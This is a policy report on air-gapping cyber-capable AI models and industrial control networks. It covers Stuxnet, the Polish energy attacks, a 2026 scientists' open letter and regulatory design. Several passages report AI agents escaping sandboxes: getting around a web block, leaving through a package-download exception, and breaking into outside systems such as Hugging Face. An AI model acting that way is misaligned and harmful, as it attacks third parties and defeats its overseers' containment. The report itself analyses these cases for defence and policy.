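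A company that isolates its systems bears these costs itself, while much of the benefit goes to organisations its models might otherwise have attacked. It may also fall behind competitors that don't isolate theirs. Gekker and colleagues argue similarly for public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. Their experts ranked public-private partnerships for AI security sixth in importance.

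### The objection from open-weight models

The expense of isolating a model may be hard to justify if anyone can soon download one that is nearly as capable. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Epoch expected the gap to shrink quickly. The estimate is older than all the models in the 2026 incidents and isn't specific to hacking, so the current lag could be quite different.

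An attacker may not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. OpenAI argued in an April 2026 action plan that even capable mid-range models can give attackers a meaningful advantage. News Anyway describes a test by the security company Frontier Security in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 used command-line tools to get around a sandbox's block on web traffic and looked for answers that were freely available online. The model didn't break into anyone's system, so the test is evidence of weak containment rather than of great hacking skill.

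The objection is much weaker against isolating tests than against isolating weights. An air gap stops a model from attacking outsiders while it is being tested, whatever models other people have. For example, the existence of Kimi K3 wouldn't have made OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face any less harmful.

The usual reply about stolen weights is that a delay of a few months is valuable if defenders use it. While only the developer and chosen partners have access to a model, they can use it to find software flaws and have them fixed before attackers get a similar model. Developers can do some of this work inside an isolated network. Astra discovered two zero-days during a test on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and OpenAI began reporting them to its maintainers.

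The value of the delay depends heavily on how quickly maintainers fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and they fix a constant share of the remaining ones each month. The table shows how many would be left when an equally capable open-weight model appeared, using the two ends of Epoch's old range.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Left after 5 months | Left after 22 months |
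|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 904 | 641 |
| 10 per cent | 590 | 98 |
| 30 per cent | 168 | Fewer than 1 |

Five months is enough to remove most of the flaws if repairs are fast, but even a long delay leaves most of them open if repairs are slow. The calculation leaves out new flaws and assumes all flaws are equally useful to attackers, who may need only one.

Stealing the weights would shorten the delay, possibly to nothing, because the thief would have the model itself and wouldn't need to wait for an imitation. The delay is therefore a reason to protect the weights, but it also limits how long protecting them matters.

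Strict isolation could also waste the delay by preventing defenders from using the model. In the same action plan, OpenAI opposed both unrestricted release and confining advanced hacking abilities to a few selected organisations. The company sells access to these models, so it has a commercial reason to prefer wide access. But if nobody outside the laboratory can use a model, it will help repair only the software its developer chooses to examine.

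## Isolating power, water and other critical infrastructure

A water or electricity company cannot control who obtains a model that can hack, but it can decide which of its own machines an attacker can reach. Such companies used to have some protection because attacking their specialised industrial control systems took expertise and effort that deterred many hackers. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that security experts see AI dramatically lowering that barrier, while also giving defenders new tools.

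### The layers of a control network

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide by CISA and eight partner agencies, matches each level with the kinds of AI that companies use or might use there. The table applies the model to a waterworks.

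| Level | Equipment | Example in a waterworks | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Chlorine sensors, pumps, valves | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | A small computer that sets the chlorine dose | Small models that spot abnormal readings |
| 2 | Local supervision | The operators' screens | Early warning of faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The *historian*, a database of past readings | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
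| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, billing, planning | Language models, agents, data analysis |

A command that reaches a controller at level 1 can change what happens to the water. An intruder in the billing system can do expensive damage, but can't operate a valve without first reaching the lower levels. The main boundary therefore usually lies between levels 3 and 4. An operator can leave the two sides unconnected, which is an air gap, or connect them through a one-way link or a firewall.

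Many plants also have a demilitarised zone (DMZ) at this boundary, a small separate network where one side leaves data and the other collects it. Further boundaries inside the plant can limit the damage if an intruder gets in. For example, an operator can allow a sensor to communicate only with its own controller.

### A waterworks that accepts no commands

Suppose a waterworks has 2,000 sensors, each producing a 50-byte reading every second. That comes to 100 kilobytes a second, which a modest fibre link can easily carry. Controllers set the chlorine dose, operators at the plant supervise the controllers, and a database called the historian stores the readings.

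The company's office needs those readings for planning and for reports to the regulator. A one-way link copies each one to a second historian in the buffer zone. Managers look up the readings there and never connect to the plant. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published with partners in 2026, recommends this arrangement for sharing plant data.

If criminals take over the office network through an infected email, they can read, delete or falsify its copy of the plant's readings. They can't change the chlorine dose, because the office network can't send commands to the plant. But a manager who sees a falsified reading might telephone the control room and demand more chlorine. The operators need to check any such request against the original readings, which the criminals can't alter.

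The company could get a similar result more cheaply by setting a firewall to allow only outgoing traffic. The NCSC accepts this as a basic measure but suggests considering one-way hardware for high-risk plants. A wrong setting can let incoming traffic through a firewall, but not through one-way hardware.

The one-way link makes some work harder. An engineer at home can see that a pump is failing but has to call someone at the plant to switch it off. The pump's manufacturer can't log in to repair it, and staff have to bring in updates on disks after the kind of checks an isolated AI laboratory needs. The plant also has to run its own clock, login system and backups. ASD's ACSC (2026), the cyber centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, lists shared services like these among the hidden dependencies that can cause an outage when a plant disconnects.

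### What Stuxnet showed

The best-known attack on an isolated plant used the Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose control network had no internet connection. Someone probably carried the malware in on a memory stick or a contractor's laptop, perhaps without knowing. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators recordings of normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

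Because the attackers couldn't count on controlling Stuxnet once it was inside, they needed a state's resources and detailed knowledge of the plant. The air gap didn't stop them, but it made the attack far harder than logging in remotely would have been.

AI could reduce that difficulty if malware could carry a model that explores an unfamiliar plant without outside instructions. A very capable model would currently need more computing power than most control rooms have, and no such attack appears to have been publicly reported.

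Stuxnet also showed that operators can't always trust their screens, and much simpler attacks have since caused the same problem. In April 2026, US agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting industrial controllers connected to the internet. According to Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, the hackers had altered the information on operators' displays and caused disruption and financial losses, though the agencies reported no catastrophic physical failure. Operators can use a hand-held meter or a pressure gauge with no network connection to check what a screen shows.

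### Gaps that exist only on paper

A plant's network diagram may show no outside connections even when several exist, such as a modem that a turbine's manufacturer installed to diagnose faults remotely, or a forgotten radio link. In some plants, the control and office networks share switches, and only software settings keep their traffic apart. ASD's ACSC calls that kind of separation "minimally effective" and accepts it only as a temporary measure. Under its definition, physically separate networks can't share switches, routers or any other active equipment.

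Remote access for suppliers is a particular problem where every device inside the plant can reach every other, because a contractor who logs in to service one machine can reach all of them, and so can anyone who steals the contractor's password. The NCSC recommends routing suppliers through a monitored intermediary in the buffer zone and opening the connection only while they need it. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate advises agencies to assume that contractors' devices are already compromised. He recommends first finding the existing remote connections, including those the security team doesn't know about.

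A technician's laptop can carry malware across even a real air gap if it connects to a hotel's Wi-Fi one day and a plant's controllers the next. Shared passwords are also a risk. If an installer uses the same password at 50 sites, an intruder who learns it at one can use it to get into the other 49.

Attacks in Poland in December 2025 show how several of these weaknesses can combine. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant on 29 December, during a cold spell. Their aim was purely destructive. They had got in through security devices that were reachable from the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026).

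The attackers also reached a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people, through a private mobile network that an electricity distribution company used to communicate with wind farms and other sites. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that they entered the network through equipment at a wind farm they had already broken into. A wrong setting let any device on the network contact any other, including a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password. The controller was also connected to the plant's control network.

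The attackers explored the plant for about a week. On 29 December they stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. No customers lost heat or electricity.

The plant's firewall was little help because the attackers had come in by another route. They tried to log in to the firewall from inside and failed. One account name they tried was associated with a company that installs remote-control equipment at renewable energy sites, so they may have been hoping for a shared password.

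CERT Polska established that the controller wasn't exposed to the internet, but it wasn't isolated either. The team found the same wrong setting at other Polish organisations and believes it is widespread abroad. It advises companies that can't check how someone else has configured a private network to trust that network no more than the internet.

CERT Polska doesn't report that the attackers used AI, and much of the attack relied on weaknesses known for decades. There is some evidence of AI in attacks elsewhere. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, summarises an industry coalition's November report, which cites CISA warnings that attackers use AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers. Those attackers also exploit internet-exposed devices and outdated software, so most of the remedies are ones operators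 already knew.

### Isolation and patching

Industrial equipment may stay in service for decades, long after its manufacturer has stopped issuing security updates. Even when an update exists, installing it may mean stopping the process, so a treatment plant may have to wait for its next planned shutdown. A faulty update could also halt the water supply, which is why Dimachkie warns against automatic repairs.

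An air gap gives operators more time to patch a flaw because an attacker can't exploit a machine they can't reach. It also protects against weaknesses that patches can't fix. Some older industrial protocols can't verify who sent a command, so a controller carries out commands from anyone who can contact it.

However, isolation slows patching. ASD's ACSC names three risks of running systems in isolation: they miss updates, outsiders can see less of what is happening, and staff rely more on removable media that may be infected. The machines that scan those media can also fall behind on updates, which makes them worse at detecting new malware.

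Isolating a plant delays security patches, so the gap has to keep out enough attackers to make up for the delay. Suppose researchers discover ten serious flaws a year in a plant's equipment. A connected plant that patches each flaw after a month has an average of 0.83 unpatched flaws. An isolated plant that patches only at its annual shutdown leaves each flaw open for six months on average, so it has about five. If risk rises in proportion to the number of unpatched flaws, the isolated plant is safer only if its gap makes an attacker at least six times less likely to reach the equipment.

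A real air gap probably does much better than that against remote attackers. But a plant that is still connected despite its supposed air gap is worse off than an ordinary connected one, because its managers delay patches in the belief that nobody can get in. The balance also shifts when models such as Claude Mythos Preview find flaws faster. If the number of flaws found rises from ten to 100 a year, the isolated plant still has six times as many open flaws as the connected one, but it now has about 50 that anyone who crosses the gap could exploit.

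The calculation assumes the company knows which equipment it has. Isolation can make that harder, since a central security team can't scan a disconnected plant. When a manufacturer announces a flaw in a controller, someone may have to visit each site and read the labels. If the company keeps an accurate inventory and updates it after every repair, it can check its records instead, then decide which sites need the patch soon and which can wait.

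The NCSC treats isolation of obsolete equipment as a temporary measure and asks operators to set a date for replacing it. Because the old equipment can't defend itself, the agency wants the devices at the boundary to be modern, regularly updated and easy to replace without stopping the plant.

### Preparing to disconnect

Official guidance in 2026 has focused on preparing plants to disconnect in a crisis. On 5 May, CISA announced CI Fortify, an initiative for critical infrastructure. Its central assumption, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, is that in a conflict outside connections will be unreliable and attackers "will have some access to the OT network". CISA tells operators to identify their most important customers, such as military bases, and plan to keep serving them while isolated for weeks to months. It also tells operators to practise replacing systems and working manually in case isolation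 fails.

In July, CISA and ASD's ACSC followed this with detailed joint advice. They consider physical isolation the most effective protection, but accept that it may not be feasible for companies that depend on the internet or have sites spread over a large area. They advise such companies to use separate devices to encrypt traffic between sites, and to treat the telephone company's network as hostile.

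Their example is a fictional electricity transmission company that disconnects in five steps as the threat grows:

1. It blocks staff who work from home from reaching the control systems.
2. It blocks remote access from its own offices.
3. It cuts all connections between the office and control networks.
4. It cuts less important links to other control networks.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

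The company decides in advance what will trigger each step. It also tests all its vital systems together, because a test of one system may not reveal what the others depend on. If it has a one-way link out of the plant, it may be able to keep monitoring the readings through that link while everything else is disconnected.

An isolation plan depends on noticing the danger in time. The attackers in Poland began exploring the smaller plant's network days before they damaged anything. Disconnecting on the morning of the attack would have ended their control, but it couldn't have prevented damage from malware they had already left behind. The plan therefore also needs good monitoring and clean backups.

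Few companies seem ready to run for weeks without their usual systems. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisation could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd. The figure probably understates how long plants could run disconnected, because an isolated plant can still use its own computers. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that operators also face vendor and licensing hurdles. For example, a program that has to check its licence online might stop working during an emergency disconnection.

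CI Fortify isn't binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to become a baseline that companies will find hard to ignore after an incident, for instance in a dispute with an insurer (Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026)).

The NSA has taken a complementary approach for military and national security systems. Its October guidance, described in ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, applies *zero trust*, in which operators assume that intruders may already be inside and keep checking every user, device and message. This addresses the main weakness of relying on a boundary, that someone who gets past it may face no further obstacles.

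### AI inside the plant

AI gives companies a new reason to connect their plants to the internet, because the most capable models run in distant data centres. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so a plant can become connected when it replaces an old machine. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask suppliers whether a product can run on site, and to insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

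The agencies distinguish between the small predictive models that companies typically use near the machinery and the language models they use in the office. Because language models can invent plausible but false information, the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Where any AI system takes an active part in control, the agencies want a person involved and a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation.

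For analysis, CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent access to the plant's systems. The one-way link at the waterworks fits this preference. They give the fictional example of a company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25 per cent and reduce maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The model needs only the generator's readings. The company would gain almost nothing by letting it send commands, because 30 days is enough time for an engineer to read the prediction in the office and arrange a repair.

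With a one-way link, a remote model cannot adjust pumps or power flows from minute to minute. The company could instead install a small model inside the plant, as some modern controllers allow. Such a model becomes less accurate as the process changes, so staff would have to carry in each retrained version. They would also need to keep their manual skills, which the agencies warn may fade if operators rely heavily on AI.

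These recommendations are voluntary and predate the incidents of summer 2026. The preferred setup, which sends data out with no way back in, would still limit what both a misbehaving agent and a human intruder could do.

### How much to reconnect

The case for fewer connections is strongest where a plant only needs to send readings to the office and never needs to receive commands. A two-way connection there adds risk for little benefit. So does leaving controllers open to the internet, or keeping a supplier's connection on all year for a repair every few months. A company can remove these connections without giving up modern monitoring, and doing so would help against both human attackers and AI agents.

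Infrastructure operators have good reasons to keep other connections. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and one person works about 35 of them. A water company with 50 remote pumping stations would need about 240 people to staff them all. With remote control, a few people in one room can run the stations and respond to a burst main within seconds. A one-way link would still let them see the problem, but someone would have to drive to the station to close the valve.

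Electricity companies are even less able to disconnect, because supply and demand have to match at every moment. A distribution company isolated from its wind and solar farms would know less about their output and might be unable to reduce it, which could itself cause a power cut. For these sites, encrypted links and strict limits on which devices can communicate are more realistic than an air gap. The Polish attack might have ended at the wind farm if the private mobile network had stopped its devices from contacting each other.

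Security also depends partly on connections. A specialist team that watches 100 plants can notice an attack that a small plant's own staff would miss. A one-way link is enough to send the team a plant's logs, but the team can't intervene through it, so the plant needs someone on site who can act on a warning.

Small utilities may have nobody available for that. The industry coalition's November report called for better cybersecurity funding for infrastructure operators with few resources. The coalition represents security companies, which stand to gain from such spending, but the difficulty is real. If a small water company had to cut its supplier's remote access and couldn't afford local technicians, it might be safer from hackers but slower to repair a broken pump.

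## The calls to make isolation a rule

On 13 October 2026, a group of scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), asking organisations to disconnect cyber-capable models from the internet by default. Until then, developers had mostly decided for themselves how far to isolate their models. The letter has no legal force, as InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) points out. A government could turn the letter's main request into law, but would first have to settle several questions the signatories left open.

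### What the scientists asked for

The letter fits on a page and makes three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems" and use an air gap as their initial default.
- An international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, should write standards for alignment and for containment methods that allow more outside access than an air gap does. It should also keep a record of containment failures.
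- Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

In computer security, "high assurance" usually means strong evidence that a system works as intended, such as exhaustive testing or mathematical proof. The scientists don't say how much evidence they want. An air gap is an obvious first step because inspectors can verify it more easily than a software barrier.

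The signatories describe two ways to see the summer's incidents. One is that the models behaved in ways their developers hadn't predicted, which is a reason for more alignment research. The other is that the developers were guilty of "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". They conclude that models need to become more predictable and sandboxes stronger. They expect further incidents to do far more damage to critical infrastructure unless there are immediate changes.

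They also argue that what a connected model may do should depend on how well people can predict its behaviour. For example, if an agent does something harmful in one task out of 100,000 and a company gives it a million tasks a month, it will take about ten harmful actions a month. Those ten will probably do little damage if the agent can only read saved web pages, but each could be a break-in if it can run code on other people's computers. The company can reduce the danger by making the agent more reliable or, much more quickly, by giving it fewer powers.

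The air gap is therefore meant to last only until the new body has standards for connecting models safely. Landymore (2026) reports in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* that the scientists want AI systems isolated until "they're proven safe", but the letter doesn't set that condition. Under the letter's proposals, a developer could reconnect a model once its containment met the standard, even if nobody had proved the model itself safe.

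Other reports also made the letter sound stronger or narrower than it is. The title of Nichols (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, calls the proposed body a regulator, although the scientists don't ask for it to have powers to license or punish anyone. NDTV describes isolation during testing, but the letter also covers development and deployment.

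If "deploying" is read literally, the recommendation would disconnect commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra from their customers. But the signatories also discuss how to limit the actions of "all internet-connected AI models", so they expect some models to stay online. They don't say whether those could include a cyber-capable model that is already on sale.

### Who signed, and how many

The best-known signatories are the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Computer security specialists also support the letter. Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026) names Ron Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA encryption method. elDiarioAR's *Más de 400 científicos denuncian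 la “negligencia” de los laboratorios de IA* names Carmela Troncoso, scientific director of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy.

Some signatories have ties to the Canadian government. Global News lists Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who co-lead the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield, a member of the prime minister's new AI advisory council.

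The reported number of signatures varies because the organisers kept collecting them after publication, as elDiarioAR notes. NDTV reported more than 200 on the first day, probably from an early list. A copy of the letter from the same day has 420 names, and Washington Hispanic's *Exigen un organismo internacional para supervisar la IA* gives the same figure. dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, and by 19 October InfoCom was reporting 499.

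### The replies

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, he attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering errors and doesn't see them as a sign of an existential threat from AI.

LeCun's diagnosis is compatible with much of the letter. The signatories don't mention existential threats, and they accept that better sandboxes and procedures could have prevented the incidents. If bad engineering caused the break-ins, that is a good reason to require better engineering. The disagreement matters more for how long isolation should last. If developers only have to correct ordinary mistakes, they could reconnect their models within months. If the models' unpredictability is also to blame, reconnecting them safely may have to wait for progress in alignment research, and nobody can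 predict how long that will take.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act is enough to manage the risk from uncontrolled AI systems, TVN24 reports. The Act imposes security duties on developers of the most capable models but does not require them to use an air gap.

The US government prefers voluntary commitments. NDTV reports that the Trump administration opposes binding regulation that could hinder innovation, given the fierce competition with China. No US federal law specifically governs these models. On 29 September, two weeks before the letter, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor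 and a board committee.

Companies can sign a voluntary agreement within weeks and change it as the technology changes, and a few signatures can cover most of the leading American developers. But TVN24 notes that the accord has no enforcement mechanism. A company that isolates its models at great expense has no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

TVN24 and Infobae report that the scientists consider voluntary commitments insufficient. The signatories don't say this directly in their letter or mention the accord, but they write that organisations "must" report containment failures, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme.

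In the August open letter on cyber defence, OpenAI and many other companies argued that there is limited time to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* lists wider access for defenders among the letter's three principles, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face among its supporters. Wider access is compatible with isolating models before release, but it conflicts with isolating them afterwards because defenders outside the laboratory would lose access too.

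### Which models a rule would cover

A law would have to be much more precise than a one-page letter. For example, an imaginary model called Heron cost $60 million in computing to train. Its developer plans to test it for six weeks and then sell access over the internet. A hospital software company wants to use Heron to look for flaws in its products. In hacking tests, Heron has a 10 per cent chance of solving each task on each attempt.

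Legislators could define cyber-capable models by the cost or size of their training, which a developer knows before testing starts. But a model can be above one threshold and below another. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, applies to models trained with more than $100 million of computing, so Heron would fall below its threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. If a chip costs $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, Heron's $60 million would buy about 4 × 10^25 calculations, which is above the EU's threshold.

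Neither number measures hacking ability. A small model trained on software flaws might be much better at hacking than a large one trained mainly on medical records.

Legislators could instead use a test score, for example by calling a model cyber-capable if it solves at least half of a standard set of hacking tasks. With one attempt at each task, Heron solves about 10 per cent, well below that threshold. With ten independent attempts, its chance of solving each task is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, which puts it above the threshold. The rule would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and whether testers switch off its safeguards.

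A score also can't protect anyone during the first test. The developer has to test Heron's hacking ability to learn whether it needs isolation, and that is the kind of work that went wrong in 2026. A rule could solve this by treating every model above a modest size as cyber-capable until an isolated test shows otherwise. Heron would start behind an air gap and leave it only if its scores were low. Because the developer would then have a reason to test half-heartedly, someone else would have to check how thorough the tests were.

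A government agency could also decide case by case. The US already does a version of this under Executive Order 14409, which has the director of the NSA designate models for a voluntary review. aicentral notes in *Thinking Outside the Box* that the criteria are classified, so a developer can cross the threshold without knowing where it is. That would be a serious drawback in a binding rule, because Heron's developer would need months of notice to build an isolated facility.

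Any fixed threshold would also cover more models each year as ordinary models improve, including some that are no better at hacking than the open-weight models available at the time. Isolation would be worth requiring for those models only before their release.

### From training to release

The narrowest rule would cover only tests of hacking. Heron would spend six weeks on an isolated network and then be released as usual. This would be relatively cheap, but it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents had already found a way out during training.

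A better rule would cover any work before release in which a computer carries out the model's commands. Heron's developer would have to train it on saved web pages and simulated websites, as OpenAI now does, and air-gap the machines that run its code. The rule should also cover outside testing companies and government evaluators. Otherwise, a developer could comply in its own building while a contractor ran the same model online. The scientists' wording already covers these groups because it applies to organisations that build or test models.

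Requiring an air gap after release would end Heron's public service. The hospital software company could use Heron only if it received a copy of the weights and ran it on its own isolated network, and most small companies couldn't afford the computers needed to do that.

Legislators could instead require the developer to switch off network access by default on the machines where Heron runs commands for customers. OpenAI offers this as an option with Astra. The hospital software company could still use Heron to search its code for flaws. But customers can also connect Heron to tools on their own computers, which the developer has little control over.

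The rule also has to define the gap. If it requires only "disconnection from the internet", Heron's developer might comply by using a software setting that an agent with administrator powers could reverse. If it requires a single sealed building, a developer with researchers in several cities couldn't use the encrypted links that the draft SL5 standard permits. One solution is to require a physical gap around the machines that run Heron's commands, while letting researchers elsewhere see the results through a one-way link.

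### Inspectors

The simplest way to enforce the rule is to have developers certify that they comply, but events at OpenAI give reason to doubt such certifications. According to elDiarioAR, employees warned OpenAI's management that the company's agents were behaving dangerously, and management continued the experiments to avoid delaying its commercial plans. Even an honest developer can be wrong. Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood whether their test machines were online.

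An outside auditor would have less reason to overlook a problem, though this advantage shrinks somewhat if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An inspector who makes one surprise visit every 13 weeks has only about a 46 per cent chance of arriving during Heron's six weeks of tests. It would be safer to require an inspection before each series of tests, then seal the unused network sockets and record any change to the cabling.

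Besides checking cables, the inspector would need a list of every place that holds Heron's weights or runs its commands, including machines that belong to other companies. She would also have to understand any guard that lets data out. Few people have these skills, and many of them work for AI developers or for companies that do testing for those developers.

Governments could send their own evaluators, but these depend on the cooperation of the country where the developer is based. TVN24 reports that in October the Trump administration lifted a block on giving American models to the UK's AISI, which restored the institute's early access for safety tests. An international inspectorate could face the same problem if one government can cut off its access to the models. Inspectors also need to be checked themselves, as AISI's own test failure in July showed.

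### Exceptions

Every workable rule would need exceptions, and the letter doesn't say who should grant them before the international body exists. Heron's developer might ask to test Heron's web research on the live internet for two days, to let the hospital software company use Heron early because criminals are attacking its products, and to let Heron download software packages during training.

The download request resembles the exception that let OpenAI's agents out, though it sounds like the most harmless of the three. A busy official who judged requests by their purpose might approve it without much thought. It is safer to judge them by what can pass through the connection, whether it forwards requests elsewhere, and how long it stays open. Staff could carry in a fixed collection of packages instead, which would make the connection unnecessary.

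If each permitted connection has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a way out, and the risks are independent, a developer with 50 connections has about a 40 per cent chance that at least one fails. An official who considers each request separately could find every one acceptable and still approve so many that the combined risk is dangerous. Limiting the number of connections permitted at once and giving each an automatic end date would help.

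Each party that could make the decision has a conflict of interest. A developer's managers want to meet their deadlines. A government may be too generous to its own armed forces and intelligence agencies, which might want to use connected models for hacking. An independent regulator has less to gain from approval, but may refuse requests that would help defenders because it fears blame. In an emergency such as the attack on the hospital software, the developer could grant access for a few days if it told the regulator at once and recorded everything Heron did.

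An "initial default" of isolation also needs an end point. If it lasts until an international body agrees on standards, developers have a strong incentive to help write them, but a single uncooperative government could prolong the isolation for years. If it expires on a fixed date, developers can wait for that date instead of helping. As a compromise, a national regulator could approve safe connection methods one at a time until international standards are ready. Heron's developer could then reconnect the system for software downloads long before anyone had agreed on how to let it browse freely.

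### Reporting failures

The letter's reporting requirement might be easier to introduce than isolation, because it doesn't force anyone to redesign a laboratory. InfoCom reports that two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it from Anthropic. They might never have known otherwise. Google kept its model's break-ins to itself for about two months. Under a reporting rule, it would have had to tell the international body about them.

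elDiarioAR links the request to a wider complaint about secrecy. A panel of 40 independent experts created by the United Nations identified the gap between what companies know and what society knows as a major structural problem with AI. Regulators deciding whether to relax isolation would also need these reports. If they hear only about the failures that companies choose to publish, they can't tell whether a containment method works well or whether its users are discreet.

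The rule would have to define a failure. If Heron exploits a flaw in its sandbox but a second barrier stops it, nobody outside is harmed, yet other laboratories that use the same sandbox would want to know. Including such near misses would produce far more reports, most of them minor. Delaying publication until developers had repaired the flaw would also be reasonable, which may be why the signatories wrote that incidents should "eventually" become public.

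### Shutdown orders, export controls and EU law

Governments have other instruments, although most were designed for different problems. The table shows how each would affect Heron during its six weeks of tests.

| Instrument | Legally binding? | Main requirement or power | Effect on Heron's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| October letter | No | Air gap by default | Heron would be offline if its developer agreed |
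| White House Accord | No | Internal controls and an external auditor | Depends on the company |
| AI Kill Switch Act | If passed | Developers must be able to stop a model on order | Probably none, because Heron cost too little |
| US export controls | Yes | Government can block access to a model | Blocking customers' access wouldn't take the test machines offline |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Developers must reduce systemic risks and secure their models | Uncertain until Heron goes on sale in the EU |

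Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to aicentral, the bill would require developers of the most capable models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, order any of these steps against a system judged capable of catastrophic harm.

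The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model above the $100 million training threshold, which CISA would revise annually. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day. For a company that just meets the revenue minimum, that is about 15 times its daily revenue from the model, so the penalty would be hard to absorb as a routine business expense. The revenue test could exclude a new company that has a powerful model but no customers yet.

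A shutdown order works only after someone notices the danger. In July, officials could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its agents until someone knew the agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. A kill switch would still be useful when an air gap fails or when a released model has none. The bill would also make companies report certain incidents and preserve model weights and activity records for investigators, which overlaps with what the scientists want.

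The US government showed in June 2026 that it could act without a new law. According to aicentral, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to suspend global access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For the first twelve days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, the White House also limited access to partners it had vetted. Lieu and Moran cite both cases and call export law an awkward tool for this purpose.

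In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, executives and technical leaders objected to the June action. They agreed that AI makes software flaws much easier to find and exploit, and that Anthropic's models were good at this. But they asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross to lift the restrictions and commit to an open, scientific process for judging such risks. A rule on isolation could meet that demand if its criteria and exceptions were public.

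Export controls can take effect quickly, but they restrict who may use a model without limiting what it can reach. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Washington had restricted in June, both took unauthorized actions on the live internet during AISI's tests in July. Keeping OpenAI's models from foreign customers wouldn't have protected Hugging Face either, because it is based in New York.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a binding containment duty. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

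Virkkunen therefore has a reasonable case for models already on sale in Europe. The Commission could argue that a developer hasn't reduced its risks enough if its agents can reach the internet through a badly protected service. The case is less clear before a model goes on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development at that stage, but Article 55 also refers to risks that stem from a model's development. If Heron broke into a European hospital during a test in the United States, months before its release, lawyers could argue over whether the Act applied.

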